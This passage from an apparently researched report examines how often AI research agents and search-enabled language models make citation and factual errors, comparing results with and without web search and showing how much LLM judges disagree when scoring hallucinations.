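Summaries of single documents had far fewer errors than summaries that combined several. MS-Agent's single-document summaries had errors in 0.9% of sentences and TrajectoryKit's in 14.9%, compared with 62.0% for AI-Q, which summarised all the results for a query together.

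Hirsch and colleagues then tested two changes to AI-Q that did not affect how it searches. In one version, they gave the orchestrator excerpts from the sources instead of the notes. In the other, they prompted it not to use information without a citation. Both changes raised the share of adequately cited sentences from about 64.5% to 70%, with no loss of report quality. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so the true gain could be quite small.

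The citation errors happened after retrieval, so better queries would not have prevented them. Better queries might have prevented some of the hallucinations, since an agent may invent a figure because its searches didn't find it. The method checks each agent only against the text it received, so it can't detect evidence that the searches missed.

Some cited references don't exist. Shi and colleagues' *Citation Hallucination Determines Success* (2026) reports hallucinated reference rates of 2.9% to 36.8% for six medical research systems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes this failure from citing a real page that doesn't support the claim. The paper also summarises DRACO, a benchmark of 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.

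### Factual errors with and without web search

Running the same model with search on and off shows the total effect of searching. OpenAI did this in August 2025 for the GPT-5 system card, its report on its tests of the new model. On FActScore, a test in which models write short biographies, OpenAI found error rates of 3.7% to 37.7% across seven models without browsing, and 1.0% to 5.7% across five of those models with browsing.

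If the two models missing from the second test were the weakest, the drop in the upper limit is misleading, but the other five would still have averaged 5.5% without browsing and 3.0% with it. Search therefore cut their errors by at least 45%. It made less difference on LongFact-Concepts, a set of questions about general concepts, probably because the models already knew most of the answers. Error rates there were 0.8% to 5.9% without browsing and 0.6% to 4.5% with it.

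The same card reports a test on real ChatGPT prompts in which every model could browse. OpenAI found errors in 12.7% of the claims made by o3 and 4.5% of those made by gpt-5-thinking, which it lists as o3's successor. Both could search, so the drop of almost two thirds came from some other difference between them. The newer model may have written better queries, used the results more accurately or learned more facts in training.

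OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, reports further progress. On three sets of deliberately difficult prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. An AI grader with web access checked whether claims were true, but not whether the model's own sources supported them. The card compares different models, but never the same model with and without search.

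The most recent direct comparison of answers with and without web search comes from HalluHard, a benchmark from February 2026. It has 950 hard opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two more questions from a simulated user. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search and about 30% with it, the lowest rate of any model tested. GPT-5.2 Thinking with search had a rate of 38.2%. These rates don't show whether the remaining errors came from failed searches or misread pages.

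A model that receives suitable documents can do better still. *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* (2025) tested several models on 130 neurology questions, asked four times each, and had people check the answers against professional guidelines. GPT-4o answered correctly 60% of the time from memory and 87% with a document collection. Its clearly wrong answers fell from 12% to 4%, and its remaining answers were partly inaccurate. A Llama-based system that searched the web instead was right 67% of the time and wrong 11%. The systems used different models, so the documents may not explain the whole gap.

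### How much the judge matters

Many of these rates depend on a language model's judgment of whether a source supports a claim. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, show how unreliable such judgments can be. They took 916 answers that a detector had flagged for unsupported claims and repaired them by deleting the suspect claims, replacing them with source text or rewriting them. Three models then judged all the versions with the same prompt. The table shows the percentage of answers each judge labelled hallucinatory.

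| Judge | Original | Claims deleted | Claims replaced | Claims rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 93.6 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4 | 65.3 | 69.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.2 | 95.0 | 96.4 | 97.7 |

One judge gave a rate of 65.2% and another gave 97.7% for the same rewritten answers. The judges ranked the four versions in the same order, so they are more useful for comparing systems than for measuring how often any one system fails.

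Human annotators had found nothing wrong with 176 of the original answers, but the judges labelled 74% to 98% of these hallucinatory. These percentages probably overstate the judges' usual rate of false alarms, because the detector had also flagged all 176, so they may have been unusually hard to judge. The humans may also have missed some errors. Still, Gemma's labels for the original answers agreed with the human labels barely more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.03).

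Scoring whole answers makes the problem worse, because the answers contained almost nine claims on average and a single flagged passage was enough to fail the whole answer. A judge that wrongly flagged 15% of claims at random would fail about three quarters of good answers of this length. For the same reason, a rate per answer looks worse than a rate per claim, and long answers look worse than short ones. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, which may account for some of the difference between them.

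The 2026 audits used newer judges and checked them against people, though not very thoroughly. Hirsch and colleagues' judge, GPT-5 mini, matched human annotators' labels on 76% of 50 sentences. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of their judge's decisions by hand but don't report how often they agreed with it. Their judge failed any claim it was uncertain about, which would lower the scores. Citation accuracy was much higher in an earlier test with DeepResearch Bench, one of the two sources of Onweller and colleagues' questions. It ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. Newer models are unlikely to be that much worse, so much of the gap probably comes from how each study extracted and judged the claims.

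A judge's mistakes can also make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose a judge rejects 90% of unsupported claims but also 20% of supported ones. If half of a product's claims are unsupported, the judge will reject 55% of all claims (0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20%). If the developer reduces the unsupported share to 10%, the judge will still reject 27% (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20%). The developer would have cut the share of unsupported claims by four fifths, but the audit would show a reduction of only about half.
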